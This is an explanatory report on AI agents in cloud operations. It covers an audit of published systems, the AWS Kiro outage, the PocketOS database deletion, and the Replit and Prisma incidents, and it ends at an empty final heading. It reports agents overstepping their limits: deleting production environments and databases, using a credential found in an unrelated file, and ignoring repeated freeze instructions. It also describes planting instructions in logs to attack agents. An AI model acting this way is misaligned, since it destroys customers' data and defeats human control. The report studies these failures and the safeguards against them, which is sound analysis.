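Neither model was the most capable available, and Tian and colleagues chose them for their cost. On SREGym, where agents face one fault at a time, up to 78.5 percent of repairs succeeded. The two benchmarks are not directly comparable, but a company should be wary of assuming that an agent that handles single faults well could handle several at once.

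### The evidence for 22 systems

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 published systems that use language models. They recorded the most authority each system exercised in its tests, rather than what its designers intended. Fourteen gave advice, six investigated with read-only access, and two, STRATUS and Nissist, took bounded autonomous action. None used action after approval, the grade that Google, Microsoft and AWS all use for important changes. Published research therefore offers little help in judging how well approval works.

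The audit also graded the evidence for each system.

| Grade | Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design without a test | That the idea is feasible |
| E1 | A benchmark, including injected faults | How accurate the system is compared with others |
| E2 | Past production incidents, replayed offline | How accurate it is on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | A deployment or a user study | That people use it |
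| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Whether services recover better, and what else the system affects |

A company can use a tool for years without learning whether incidents would have gone worse without it, so deployment is weaker evidence than one might expect. Twelve of the 22 systems had some evidence at E3, mostly for advice or investigation. Nissist, which follows troubleshooting guides and carries out the steps it supports, reached E3 through a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS has only benchmark results, at E1. Neither has controlled evidence from production.

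Narya is the only system in the wider literature that Zhao and colleagues place at E4. It is older than these agents and was not one of the 22. It predicts failures that threaten virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud customers rent, and takes preventive actions from a small, fixed set. Its developers ran nine experiments in production and measured outcomes over 15 months. A small set of actions makes such experiments practical, because the developers can define success for each action and count how often it succeeds. But because Narya's set is small and fixed, its results provide little evidence about an agent that can choose among rollbacks, patches and configuration changes.

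Company deployments may be more advanced than the audit suggests. It included only work with a reproducible method or a sufficiently detailed account of an industrial system, and excluded claims that appeared only in marketing. Google's AI Operator is not among the 22, although it already makes some production changes without approval. A company may well have E4 evidence that it has never published. Outsiders can't give it credit for that evidence, but they shouldn't conclude that none exists.

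### What the tests leave out

Researchers cause injected faults themselves, so they can label them precisely, but this also makes the faults tidier than most real ones. Real faults may build up over weeks, come from an outside supplier or occur only when two otherwise harmless changes coincide. Cloud-OpsBench leaves out faults that require a long history to diagnose. SRE-Marathon includes overlapping faults, but it takes its mix of causes from one cloud provider's serious incidents in 2020 and 2021. Most of these tests also use the same few applications, whose code is public, so a model may have seen it in training.

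Benchmarks also rarely reward an agent for admitting that it doesn't know. Zhao and colleagues argue that some test incidents should have a cause outside the list of suspects, so that calling a person is the correct answer. Without such incidents, an agent that always has to name a cause can't learn when to stop, and the people deciding how much to trust it can't see whether it would.

Side effects get little attention because most diagnosis benchmarks give agents nothing to damage. SRE-Marathon is an exception. No agent in its main runs attempted a forbidden action, but when ReAct used GPT-5.6 Luna, 35 percent of its actions went beyond the services the incident could have affected. SRE-Marathon measures harm mainly through slow and failed requests, so it could miss corrupted orders, as could STRATUS's severity score.

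An attacker could plant instructions in the logs an agent reads during an investigation, because logs often include text that outsiders chose, such as a customer's name or the address of a page someone tried to open. Cloud-OpsBench and SRE-Marathon inject faults into code, settings and machines, but they don't include misleading text, so their scores don't measure how agents would respond to such an attack.

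Zhao and colleagues recommend treating all telemetry as untrusted data. The software that passes logs to the agent should keep them separate from the agent's instructions, remove secrets, and flag text that asks for passwords or tells the agent to run a command. The agent's tools should accept only specific, checked requests and run under an account with only the permissions they need. These limits matter because filters will probably miss some attacks. A read-only agent that followed a planted instruction could still blame the wrong service for a fault, but it could not delete a service.

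## The AWS outage of December 2025 and the dispute over blame

In December 2025, AWS engineers let an AI agent change a live system, and some customers in China lost access to a tool that tracks their spending. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026 and linked it to Amazon's own AI tools. Amazon published a rebuttal almost immediately, blaming "user error". The two sides agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests, and mostly disagree about which one caused the outage.

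### Two accounts of the outage

The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. It turns a request into a written specification, then into code and tests, and can act on the user's behalf. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

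An environment is the programs, settings and servers that a service runs on. Deleting and rebuilding is often a quick way to repair a test copy, because nobody depends on it. In production, customers lose the service until the new environment works. The published accounts give no more detail than "certain changes" and "an issue", so it is hard to judge whether a smaller repair would have been enough.

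| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A cost-management system that customers use | One service, AWS Cost Explorer |
| Where | Parts of mainland China | One of AWS's two regions in mainland China |
| For how long | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What Kiro did | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | No description; the involvement of AI was a "coincidence" |
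| What access Kiro had | The same permissions as the engineer | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| What approval Kiro needed | None from a second person | Kiro asks its user for authorization by default |
| What went wrong | Engineers let an agent act without intervention | Someone had misconfigured the access controls |

In its public reply, Amazon does not give a different duration or deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It says the event affected one of its 39 regions worldwide, each a group of data centers in one area. Corey Quinn, a longtime critic of AWS, objects to that comparison in Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. He says, without giving a source, that Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's separate Chinese system.

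The harm was small on either account. Amazon says that it received no customer inquiries about the outage and that computing, storage and databases kept working. The outage didn't stop customers' own services, though a customer whose costs jumped that day might not have noticed until the next.

### How Kiro got its access

Amazon blames the outage on a misconfigured role, AWS's term for a set of permissions. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions.

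Together, these statements suggest this sequence of events. Someone gave the engineer's role more permissions than AWS intended, and Kiro inherited all of them when the engineer started it. Kiro then decided to delete the environment. The access controls allowed the deletion because the role permitted it, and they did not check whether it was a sensible repair.

An overly broad role is more dangerous when an agent inherits it from an engineer. The engineer may hold an unnecessary permission for years without using it or even knowing about it, but an agent may try anything the role allows to finish its task. Google gives its agents separate accounts partly to avoid this risk.

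The Financial Times reported that AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but that the engineers in this case didn't need that approval. A second person is useful because someone who has spent an hour working on a fault with an agent may now share its assumptions. A colleague seeing the plan for the first time might ask whether customers were using the environment.

CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports AWS's statement that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that by default it asks for approval before taking any. This does not establish whether the approval requests were on in December. If the engineer had turned them off, Kiro could act without approval, limited only by an overly broad role. If they were on, somebody may have approved the deletion, in which case a human check failed. A senior AWS employee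 told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was approving each step.

### Could anyone with that access have done the same?

Amazon argues that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". Critics underrate this argument. AWS could have prevented the deletion by correcting the role's permissions, even if it had kept Kiro. Banning Kiro without changing the role would still have left an engineer able to delete the environment by hand.

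Zhao and colleagues' definition of a root cause also supports Amazon's position, because someone could have corrected the faulty role before Kiro made its decision. Ordinary automation can also do far more damage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, among others. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

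Amazon's argument shows that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake, but not that a person was equally likely to make it. An engineer about to delete a production environment by hand would probably hesitate, and might look for a smaller repair first. The probability of an outage depends on how often people or agents use their access badly, as well as on whether they have it.

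Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Serious mistakes are rare, so a comparison would need to cover many similar changes to be reassuring. A small one could easily miss a large difference. Suppose people cause one outage in every 10,000 changes and an agent causes three. After 1,000 changes each, there is about a 90 percent chance that people have caused none and a 74 percent chance that the agent has caused none. The agent would usually look as safe as people despite being three times as likely to cause an outage. Amazon's statements do not include the number of changes, so outsiders cannot tell how reassuring its lack of evidence is.

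### Was the outage foreseeable?

The senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The risk was foreseeable without predicting the particular deletion Kiro chose, because an agent can choose a destructive action, this one could reach production and nobody had to check its plan. AWS's usual rule that two people approve such changes supports the employee's view. The company considered one experienced engineer's judgment insufficient, so it had little reason to rely on an agent's.

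The employee spoke anonymously and after the fact, when most accidents look predictable. The reports do not mention a warning before December. Even if the outage was foreseeable, the engineer would not be solely to blame, because whoever decided that agents should inherit their users' permissions could have foreseen it too.

Amazon and the employee can both be right. The role made the deletion possible, and leaving the agent unsupervised made it more likely. But their explanations require different safeguards, some of which would also stop a person from making the same mistake.

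| Safeguard | Would it have stopped Kiro? | Would it stop an engineer acting by hand? |
|---|---|---|
| A role that cannot delete the environment | Yes | Yes |
| A separate, narrower account for the agent | Yes, if that account could not delete it | No |
| Kiro's own request for authorization | Only if the engineer read it and refused | No |
| A second person's approval of each change | Only if the reviewer understood the plan and refused | Only if the reviewer understood the plan and refused |

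Amazon's explanation supports narrowing the role's permissions, while the employee's supports giving the agent a separate account and requiring approval for its actions. A company could reasonably do all three, because roles' permissions can change over time and reviewers get tired.

AWS responded with staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access", among other measures. According to The Decoder, adding these safeguards afterwards is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error. Amazon could fairly answer that peer review also catches people's errors. But the review also adds the human check that was missing when Kiro acted, so it addresses more than the user error Amazon blamed.

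The phrase "production access" is also ambiguous, since a colleague could be reviewing every change or only who may enter production. Reviewing every change would have been much more useful in December, because a colleague would have had a chance to see the deletion before it happened. A colleague who only reviews access might approve an engineer's entry in the morning and never hear about the agent's plan that afternoon.

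### The Amazon Q Developer incident

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, a chatbot that helps engineers write code. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees linked the tool to an outage of a different system. The available accounts do not describe what the tool did. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* puts both events in December, while other outlets say only that they happened in recent months.

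Amazon first told the Financial Times that the second event had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It went further in its public post, calling the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. These statements are compatible, but someone who read only the public post could easily have concluded that there was no second event.

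If the Q Developer incident also happened within AWS, the two failures would suggest that AWS had missed a warning. If it happened in another part of Amazon, the engineers who used Kiro may never have heard of it. It would still be evidence about Amazon as a whole, because the Financial Times reported that in both cases the engineers could make changes without a second person's approval.

### Bad advice and the March 2026 review

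In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During one of them, some shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to "a software code deployment".

Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's stores, told staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently". He set aside part of a weekly operations meeting on March 10 to discuss it. A briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes another factor from the briefing, new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are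 not yet fully established".

Fortune (2026), crediting CNBC, reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion could have been a cover-up or the correction of an error. Without the evidence behind the original sentence, it shows only that someone at Amazon had considered AI a factor.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless says that "the cause was unrelated to AI". It blames the engineering team's error and the systems that let it have a broader impact than it should have.

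That explanation seems incomplete. The outdated page, the tool's inference, the engineer's decision and the lack of a limit on damage all seem to have contributed. Correcting the wiki would prevent that bad advice, while a limit on damage would also contain mistakes from other sources. The tool only gave advice, so it could cause harm only if an engineer acted on it.

Amazon's reply also covers only outages within a single week, while Roytburg reports that the original briefing described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon could be right about that week even if AI-assisted changes contributed to earlier incidents.

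### What Amazon changed

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. But an Amazon spokesperson told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that the company does not require such approval, and Amazon's public reply says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon began a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of its most important retail systems. Engineers must document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* adds that changes must also pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called the approach "controlled friction".

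Amazon's denial and the reports of a reset do not necessarily conflict. A rule that every change to the checkout system needs two reviews would cover engineers using AI without being specific to AI. It is also easier to enforce than a rule about AI-written code, because Amazon knows which system an engineer is changing but may not know whether the idea came from a chatbot. By Amazon's account, a rule restricted to AI-written code would not have applied to the engineer who followed the outdated wiki.

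Extra reviews take up engineers' time. Quinn points out that Amazon has been laying off thousands of people while relying on the remaining staff to supervise its AI tools. Roytburg counts roughly 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Many of those cut in October were middle managers, so the figures do not show that Amazon lacks engineers to review changes. Amazon had reportedly set a goal for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week, which could give reviewers more changes to read.

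### Does the "moral crumple zone" fit?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people in automated systems can serve a purpose similar to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology, and it can also draw attention away from the people who designed or managed it.

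One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that they took too much of the blame, because the control room was poorly designed and managers had ignored clogged filters for weeks.

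Amazon's public account of the Kiro outage partly fits this pattern. Blaming "user error, not AI" protects the reputation of a product that Amazon sells and draws attention to the engineer who ran Kiro. That engineer probably did not decide that agents should inherit permissions. The engineer also may not have configured the role, so "user error" could refer to either the engineer or the person who did.

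The engineer's lack of control is less certain. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) distinguishes accountable people, who should have real discretion as well as something to lose, from people in a moral crumple zone, who have only something to lose. If the engineer knew that Kiro was working in production and chose not to supervise it, they had considerable discretion. The company's target for AI use might have pushed them to use the tool, but it did not require them to leave it unsupervised. The accounts also do not name the engineer or report any punishment. Quinn says Amazon damaged its engineers' reputations to defend its AI, but the company also changed its procedures, which it would not have needed to do if it thought one careless person was the whole problem.

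The March incident resembles Three Mile Island more closely in one respect, because the engineer acted on misleading information from the system. The engineer could perhaps have checked the advice against a newer source, whereas the plant's operators had no direct gauge to consult. Amazon admitted in its reply that its own systems let the error spread, so the engineer does not take all the blame in that case either.

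Peer review could create a new moral crumple zone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against adding people to a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability, and notes that frequent requests for approval can lead people to stop checking properly. Suppose a senior engineer gets 50 proposed changes in a day and approves one that deletes a production environment. The record would show the engineer's approval, even though they had only a few minutes to review each change. A reviewer can fairly share the blame only if they had time to understand the change, could see that it affected production and were free to refuse it.

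## The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

An AI agent at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, found a token in a file and used it to delete the production database. Nobody had meant to give the agent access to production, whereas Kiro could delete a production environment because it had inherited an engineer's permissions. PocketOS got its data back about two days later, after its customers had worked through a Saturday without the data.

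### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X on April 25, 2026, the day after the deletion. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane stresses that this was an expensive flagship model, because he expected vendors to tell him he should have used a better one.

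The agent was doing a routine task in staging, PocketOS's test copy of its system, when it found that some login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do so, it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove it has permission. The agent looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know it could also delete storage.

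The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's software immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database. The whole process took nine seconds. Railway also kept PocketOS's regular backups on that volume, so the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system continued to bill them.

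Later retellings changed some of these details. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key. Java Companion, in *How Claude Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds*, describes the task as a database migration, which would have given the agent a reason to touch the database. Crane mentions neither. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that the agent used a Railway token and adds that the token gave access to everything in the account.

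### What Railway recovered and changed

Crane wrote his post before he knew whether Railway could recover anything, and on Sunday he announced that it had. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. That does not include the wait beforehand. Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

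Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back, but Halamish and Tokarev (2026) say in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security company Cyera, that it permanently lost some recent data. They published a month after the recovery, but for this claim they cite press coverage, probably from before the recovery. Crane had complained loudly about the missing records and would have had good reason to keep complaining if some had stayed missing.

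Railway's main change was to delay deletions. Its dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems, already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older route the agent used did not. Railway extended the delay to that route and to the backups. A later support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, suggests that the delay works. In it, meirelon complained that deletion requests were having no effect, and Railway replied that the volume was in its 48-hour window and that it had emailed a link for restoring it.

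Railway also promised to make it clearer how much access each token gives. It promoted a product called Guardrails, but neither of the two policies available at the time would have stopped the deletion. They restricted public web addresses and network connections.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented on its part in the deletion. Cursor does not appear to have announced any change since.

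### Five safeguards

Several safeguards already existed in some form, and PocketOS and its two vendors controlled different ones.

| Safeguard | Did it exist? | Who controlled it? | Would it alone have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Yes, in Cursor's own prompt and PocketOS's project rules | Cursor and PocketOS | No. The agent deleted the volume anyway |
| Narrow token | Partly. Railway offered narrower tokens, but this one covered the whole account | Railway designed the tokens; PocketOS created and stored this one | Yes, if the token could only change domains |
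| Confirmation step | In the dashboard, but not on the route the agent used | Railway | Probably, if only a person could confirm |
| Delayed deletion | In the dashboard, but not on the route the agent used | Railway | Yes, because Crane noticed within minutes |
| Separate backup | Yes, but PocketOS's usable copy was old and Railway's was out of its reach | PocketOS and Railway | It prevented permanent loss, but not the disruption |

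Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane says they cannot and that every one is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

Each is partly right, because those limits restrict where a token works, while Crane needed to restrict what it could do. If PocketOS used the token to manage its customers' web addresses, it probably needed one that worked in production. Such a token might still have let the agent delete the production volume, even if it were limited to production, while one limited to staging would have blocked the deletion but been useless for managing live domains. Abdelwahab describes a way to grant more detailed permissions, but Railway built it for outside applications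 that act on a user's behalf.

PocketOS could also have kept the token somewhere the agent couldn't read. Giving the agent its own identity, as Google does, would not have been enough by itself, because Railway's software checks the token but not who is using it. The software therefore treated the agent's request like one from an ordinary release script.

Scripts also make a confirmation step awkward. Companies use them to run routine changes through Railway's API with nobody watching, and a script that has to wait for a person can hold up a release. Crane would accept the inconvenience for destructive operations, and suggests making someone type the volume's name or answer a text message. The text message is the better idea, since an agent that can send a deletion request can also type a name. Crane would have received a text asking him to approve a deletion he hadn't requested, and would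 very likely have refused.

A delay works even if nobody foresees the mistake, but someone has to notice it within 48 hours. That is easy when customers can't find their bookings, but less certain for an archive that nobody opens until the end of the year. The delay also has to cover every deletion route. Railway had already built delayed deletion for volumes, but it didn't protect PocketOS because an old route bypassed it.

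Backups offer little protection if one action can destroy both the original and the copy. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and describes such a backup as a copy in the same blast radius. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only looked unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. That was good news for PocketOS, but a backup that a customer can't see or restore is not much use when the customer needs the data immediately.

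A nightly copy stored with a different company, under a login the agent could not reach, would have limited the loss to a day of bookings without any help from Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a smaller accident in which Claude deleted a year of a University of Chicago law professor's lecture notes. He recovered them from a separate copy in Dropbox.

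### Why a written rule is not a limit

A language model receives its instructions as text, together with the user's request, the files it has read and the results of its earlier commands, and all of this affects which command it produces next. An instruction not to delete anything makes a deletion less likely but cannot block the command if the model produces it anyway. Permissions can block it because ordinary software at the hosting company checks each request and refuses any deletion that the token doesn't allow.

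If a model breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 situations where breaking it looks useful, and the situations are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. However many such situations arise, a token without permission to delete volumes cannot be used to delete them, provided the hosting company has written its permission check correctly.

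Rules in plain language also leave gaps. The rule the agent later quoted forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume with a web request, which the rule's wording didn't cover. A sensible person would apply the rule to destructive web requests too, but it offers little protection when the agent's judgment is poor.

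Even an agent following an instruction never to touch production could have deleted the volume if it mistakenly believed that the volume belonged to staging.

Enforced limits can fail too. According to Crane, a Cursor employee admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in the feature that was supposed to keep agents to read-only work until a person approved a plan. An agent had deleted files after its user told it not to run anything. But a company can test enforced limits in advance, for example by trying to delete a worthless volume with the domain token. Had PocketOS done that, it would have discovered in a minute that the token could delete volumes.

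### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as the agent's testimony, but Futurism pointed out that his account is not wholly reliable because it relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself.

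The agent wrote its explanation after the deletion, in answer to an angry user's question. By then the session contained the rules, the command and confirmation that the database was gone. A model can write a convincing apology from that material whether or not the apology accurately describes what led to the command. It has no reliable way to look up the process that produced its earlier output.

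The agent might have assumed that the volume belonged to staging. It might equally have been following a common pattern from its training, in which programmers delete and rebuild a broken test system, without assuming anything about production. The agent's confession barely helps to choose between these explanations, because it could have written much the same confession in either case.

Some of the agent's apology can be checked. The session log should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before sending the request, and Crane knows whether he asked for a deletion. Anything the agent wrote before it acted would be better evidence of its reasons than the apology, though still not conclusive. Recreating the situation on a disposable copy and running it many times, changing one detail at a time, would be better still. If the agent stopped deleting volumes once their names clearly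 identified their environment, confusion between staging and production would be a good explanation.

The confession also draws attention to the agent's disobedience and away from the token. PocketOS could do little about the disobedience, but it could have replaced the token that afternoon.

### Replit in 2025 and a database reset in 2026

Repeating an instruction to an agent does not enforce it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, he told the agent 11 times not to make changes. The agent concluded that recreating the database tables was the cleanest fix, and destroyed more than 1,200 production records. The 11 warnings did not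 work as independent safeguards, because whatever led the model to disregard one could lead it to disregard the rest.

In the Replit case, as at PocketOS, the agent chose an obviously destructive step, but in July 2026 an agent destroyed a database with a command that sounded harmless. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structures, to compare two versions of the structure.

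For that comparison, Prisma can rebuild the structure in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent gave it the live database's address instead. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated instructions that lacked two of the tables. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

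The command was `prisma migrate diff`, and "diff" normally means a comparison that changes nothing, so a developer asked to approve it might well have agreed. A confirmation step would have helped only if it showed that the command was about to empty a database, and which one. A read-only login would have prevented the damage even if the developer had approved the command.

Prisma responded with an enforced limit. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announced that Prisma version 8 has no reset command and no shadow database. The change will also benefit people who make the same mistake by hand.

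Abdelwahab claims that agents tend to carry on after a mistake and make it worse. The July agent is a counterexample, since it stopped to check for damage, told the developer that the database was gone, and took the blame. Prompt reporting like this is useful, especially when a deletion can still be cancelled.

### What a count of 188 cases can show

The largest public collection of such incidents comes from Cyera, which sells data-security software, including products for controlling AI agents, and so benefits if companies worry about agents. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records, dated September 2023 to May 2026, from the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them,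 an AI system caused damage without an outside attacker.

The paper lists 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, including 65 deletions. These add up to 218, so some cases presumably appear in more than one category, though the paper does not state this. Another passage puts the number of exposed-data cases at 18. The collection also includes cases well outside software operations, such as stranded robotaxis and a trading agent that lost 62 percent of its capital.

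It isn't always clear whether an AI caused the damage, either, so anyone counting cases has to decide whether to include uncertain ones. In October 2026, sources told a Swedish newspaper that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a television season. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup but did not entirely rule out AI.

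Even a perfectly sorted collection would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without damage or how many failures stayed private. If agents carried out *A* tasks, a share *r* of them caused damage and a share *q* of those became public, the expected number of public cases is

*N* = *A* · *r* · *q*

Cyera's study supplies only *N*, the 188 cases that became public. If agents had performed a hypothetical ten million tasks and half of all failures became public, about one task in 27,000 would have caused damage. If only one failure in a hundred became public, the rate would be about one in 530.

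Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. The rise also doesn't show whether agents became more likely to cause damage on a given task. If agents did ten times as many tasks and caused damage half as often per task, the count would still rise fivefold. Crane's post, which drew millions of views, may also have encouraged others to publish their own accounts.

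The kinds of damage are also hard to compare because a deleted database is difficult to hide, while a few wrong figures in a customer's account may go unnoticed for months. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that they almost certainly undercounted failures that leave no trace. Their finding that deletions outnumber silent errors may therefore reflect what people notice and report.

Hosting companies can better estimate how often deletions are mistakes. Railway now holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions its customers reverse. If it could also tell agents' requests from those of people and scripts, it could compare the rates for each group.

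## Anthropic's on-call engineers and the limits of human checking

Anthropic, which makes the model behind the PocketOS agent, also uses Claude when its own services fail. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference in March 2026, Alex Palcuie describes how well this works. He joined the company's AI reliability team after working as a site reliability engineer at Google, and for his first three months he was the only person on call for the system that serves Claude. Since January he has turned to Claude before checking his monitoring dashboards. When people ask him whether Claude now fixes Anthropic's incidents, as they often do, he says no and points out that his team is still hiring.

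### Fraud on New Year's Eve

Palcuie divides incident response into four steps borrowed from fighter-pilot training: observe, orient, decide and act. He calls Claude "superhuman" at observing, which means gathering evidence from logs, metrics and traces.

On New Year's Eve, with few staff working, one of Anthropic's models began returning server errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. He had already written a file for Claude explaining how a request travels through Anthropic's systems. Claude searched the last hour of errors and traced them to a bug in the code that processes images. That code had run for weeks without trouble, so Claude looked at the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images, a number that triggered the bug. About 200 accounts had started sending such requests that evening. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts, opened at a rate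 of nine a minute with the same email template, and the rest had never sent a request. Claude told Palcuie that this was fraud and that he should stop looking at the errors.

Palcuie says he would only have reported a bug, and would not have called in the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve.

In another incident, programs on Anthropic's servers kept crashing. A colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and had not yet trained for on-call work gave Claude the logs. Claude found the file, the line and the error message before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs by hand. It also found the crash on two independent hardware platforms, so he didn't need to ask the cloud providers about their machines.

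When an alert arrives, he now immediately gives Claude the query behind it, and the first results are ready when he reaches his computer five or ten minutes later. Claude can also follow one request through several systems or list what the company changed shortly before an incident. In all of these tasks, Claude only gives advice or does read-only investigation.

### A lost cache that looks like a surge in demand

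Claude is much worse at working out what the evidence means. Palcuie's example is a kind of incident that Anthropic has quite often. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every token, the servers save intermediate results in a KV cache. If they lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts from the start, which takes computing power that nobody has set aside. On Palcuie's graph, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later they fall together.

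Whenever Palcuie shows Claude this graph, Claude concludes that demand has risen and Anthropic needs more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. He could add the explanation to Claude's standing instructions, but he expects Claude would still confuse correlation with cause in "the other 99 situations".

Claude attributes the errors to the extra requests, while Palcuie attributes both to the lost cache. The graph fits either explanation, so an engineer needs a different measurement to choose between them, such as the number of requests that users are sending. If that number is flat while the servers' work has doubled, the extra work comes from inside the system. Some agents in the benchmarks showed a similar weakness, naming a plausible cause without the evidence for it.

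Claude makes the same kind of mistake when it drafts postmortems, the reports that teams write after an incident. Palcuie says it jumps to a single root cause where he would list several contributing causes, and it lacks information that nobody wrote down, such as why a team never tested its backup database. He tells Claude to mark any passage it is unsure of. A postmortem becomes official only after a person has resolved every marked passage, because Claude will later use these reports to summarize the company's incidents.

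Because of these failures, he doesn't trust language models to run incident response, but he is open to letting them do more. If a rollback is easy, he would try one on Claude's suggestion and see whether the errors fall. He hopes agents will eventually handle all the standard repairs so that engineers can work on prevention. His talk describes one engineer's experience and gives no count of right and wrong diagnoses, and Anthropic has released stronger models since March.

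### What an approval needs

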